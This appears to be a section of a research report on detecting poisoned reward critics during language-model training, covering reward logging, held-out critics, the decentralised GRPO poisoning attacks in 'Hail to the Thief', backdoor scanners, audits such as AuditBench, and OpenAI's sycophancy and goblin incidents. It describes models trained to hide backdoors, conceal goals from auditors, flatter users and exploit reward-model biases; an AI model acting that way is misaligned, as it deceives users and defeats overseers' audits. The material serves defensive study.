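Once training starts, the developer can monitor what the critic rewards by logging every prompt, answer and score, with each part of the reward recorded separately. Such a log would have exposed the concealed aim in Draganov and colleagues' insider experiment.

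Rewards can also give an earlier warning than behaviour. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, answers that used the attacker's server received higher advantages than other answers before the student began to use the server more often. But they knew which answers to compare because they had planted the behaviour. A developer would have to search for the pattern, for instance by checking, for each of thousands of words, formats and tools, whether answers that contain it score higher than other answers to the same prompt. Checking 10,000 of these features at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms, few enough for people to examine.

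A developer can also keep a *held-out critic*, which scores a sample of the answers but has no influence on the reward. Otherwise, the student would learn to get high scores from it too. When the training critic's scores keep rising and the held-out critic's do not, the student may be learning something that only the training critic scores highly.

Comparing the critics' average scores can miss the bias. Suppose the poisoned critic gives its bonus of 0.05 for a behaviour that spreads from 1% to 25% of answers. The average gap between the critics then grows by only 0.012. If the gap varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing 1,000 early answers with 1,000 late ones gives a standard error of 0.009, so the change could easily be chance. Comparing the late answers that show the behaviour with those that don't would reveal a difference of 0.05 in the gap, with a standard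 error of 0.015. This again requires a person or program to check answers for that particular behaviour, and a held-out critic that doesn't share the bias.

Monitoring can have its own weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report published by the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents for misalignment.

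### Why unusual rewards are poor evidence of an attack

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) explain in *Hail to the Thief* why it is a mistake to discard answers with unusually high or low rewards. They studied decentralised GRPO, where several participants write answers, share them and train their own students on the whole collection. The critic was an untampered program that checked the final answer, and the attacker was one of the participants.

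In most experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the students had 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker added material to correct solutions, such as an irrelevant phrase, a false sum or a call to the attacker's own software library. These solutions earned full marks. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the honest participants' students learned the addition along with the solution. After about 40 training steps, nearly all of their answers contained the phrase. The false sum reached about 90%, and the library call more than 50%.

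A filter for unusual rewards would not have flagged the poisoned answers, because they scored the same as any other correct answer. It might well have removed honest ones. If a student writes 12 answers to a hard problem and gets one right, that answer scores 3.3 standard deviations above the group's average, and it is the only one worth learning from. Blagoev and colleagues point out that students especially need such rare successes early in training. Scores from a poisoned critic that adds a small bonus would stand out much less than this honest score.

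A KL penalty was not enough to stop the attacks, and checks on the answers themselves worked better. The first check relied on all the participants training identical students. It rejected an answer if any token was not among the student's 50 most likely tokens at that point. This blocked the phrase and the library but not the false sum, because the student could plausibly have written the wrong number itself.

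The second check used a separate judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which set the reward to zero for any answer it classified as malicious. It also blocked the phrase and the library. The students learned the false sum at first but unlearned it after about 50 steps. Neither check stopped an attack that made correct answers needlessly long.

The judge discarded useful data, since it rejected about a quarter of a set of good, honest solutions. A larger judge was not always better, as the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 37% of the answers containing the phrase, compared with 3.75% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. Using the student as its own judge worked poorly. A separate judge is also another critic that influences the reward, so a developer has to test it as carefully as the first.

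### Searching a finished model for backdoors

After training, a developer can search the student for backdoors. The same methods work on a critic, and it makes sense to run them on a downloaded critic before using it.

Microsoft built a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then measures how each candidate affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

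Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A judge that gives full marks whenever the trigger appears comes close to this case, unlike one whose preference only shifts its scores somewhat.

Some backdoors may also leave little evidence to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored model had anything to do with its backdoor, which responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series.

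Another approach is to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to list the tokens most affected by the change. A language model then read this one-page list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. The models it reviewed had 270 million parameters, and the main backdoor made the code they wrote contact a different web address.

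It found none of 48 backdoors in models fine-tuned with *adapters*, small sets of added weights that many developers use because they take little compute to train. Running the models on six example tasks worked better. When the reader instead saw which tokens had become more likely on those tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 with adapters.

When poisoning is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one in 27 models flagged at Bulut's rates would have one. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it isn't enough to accuse the supplier.

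Stronger auditors have produced mixed results. Bulut describes a concurrent study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both inspect and run models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with a planted backdoor, and Opus flagged 56%. On 103 public models that nobody had edited for the study, Astra raised one alarm and Opus raised two. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it didn't clear any of the public models.

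### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit looks for any hidden aim, with or without a trigger. Its results depend heavily on how the question is framed. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor examined 36 outputs from a model that wrote insecure code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. When asked whether the model followed a hidden rule, the auditor said yes in all ten trials, but it also said yes in nine of ten trials with a clean model. Asking it to identify the trigger did distinguish the two models.

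*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An auditing agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write a variety of texts for the suspect model to continue.

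Success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all after the more effective training against confession. A student learns from a critic by having its own outputs rewarded, which is more like learning from examples, so the lower success rates are probably a better estimate of how often the agent would detect a poisoned critic's influence on a student. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure false alarms.

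The audit most relevant to critics is a game that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. The suspect model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts that training gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. Further training taught it to hide this. The result resembles a student that has learned to please a faulty critic instead of its users, although no poisoned critic was involved.

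Anthropic first set this challenge for human teams and later for AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent discovered the hidden goal 13% of the time. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because individual agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings, so an outside auditor who can only chat with a model would be at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic also developed the agents on this same challenge, so they may perform worse on an unfamiliar model.

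An earlier copy of the model can also help. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. On the model from Anthropic's game, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs.

OpenAI has proposed a more direct test to detect students that seek their grader's approval. Researchers train the student on documents stating that the grader prefers one thing while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, then check which one the student follows. A student that follows the grader would be especially easy for a poisoned critic to steer. Because the test detects a general tendency to follow the grader, the developer doesn't have to guess what a particular critic rewards.

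None of these audits examined a poisoned critic. A critic's hidden aim appears in its scores, so an auditor would have to give it answers to score as well as questions to answer.

### How long two real faults lasted

Two faults at OpenAI give some idea of how long a bad reward signal can go unnoticed. Neither was an attack.

An update to GPT-4o made it excessively eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

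The results of OpenAI's automated evaluations and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days, although the reward had been part of its training for longer.

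The goblin habit lasted much longer. OpenAI first measured it in November 2025, after a safety researcher noticed the words and asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The numbers did not look alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, a second investigation connected the habit with the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI retired in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and needed a special instruction to keep goblins out of its answers in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

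The difference makes sense because flattery annoyed many users at once and could do real harm, while a single mention of a goblin was harmless and even charming. In both cases, people noticed the problem in the model's answers before anyone traced it to a reward. Someone who poisons a critic can choose a preference that is harder to notice than either, so it may last longer than four months.

### What a rollback requires

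OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update quickly because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. Restoring an old model protects users, but the developer also needs to train a replacement without the fault. That requires several things in storage:

- The student's weights from before the critic's first use and at regular intervals afterwards, along with the training algorithm's internal state.
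- The critic's weights, instructions and rubric, and the code that turned its scores into rewards. If the developer rents the critic, the provider may change it without notice, so the saved scores may be the only record of how it behaved.
- Every prompt, answer, score and preference label, marked with the version of the critic that produced it.
- A clean set of trusted labels, stored where nobody who can edit the critic can change them.
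- A record of which later datasets, students and critics used the student's outputs.

The logs take up little space. At 2,048 answers per step, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and 2,000 tokens per answer, 1,000 steps of training produce about 16 gigabytes of text. By comparison, one copy of a 30-billion-parameter student takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

It is harder to decide how far back to go, because the last version without symptoms may already contain the fault. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, for example, returning to an early step of reinforcement learning would have kept the backdoor, which was still dormant then. With a poisoned critic, the safe starting point is the last version saved before the critic gave its first score, and it is safe only if it did not learn from the same poisoned source.

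The developer then has to score or label the data again with a different critic, and do the same for any model that learned from the affected student. OpenAI could filter its data for goblins because it knew which words to look for. If a planted preference does not show in the wording, the developer will have to discard all of the student's outputs. Without a record of where those outputs went, the developer might have to discard every synthetic dataset made since the critic was first used.
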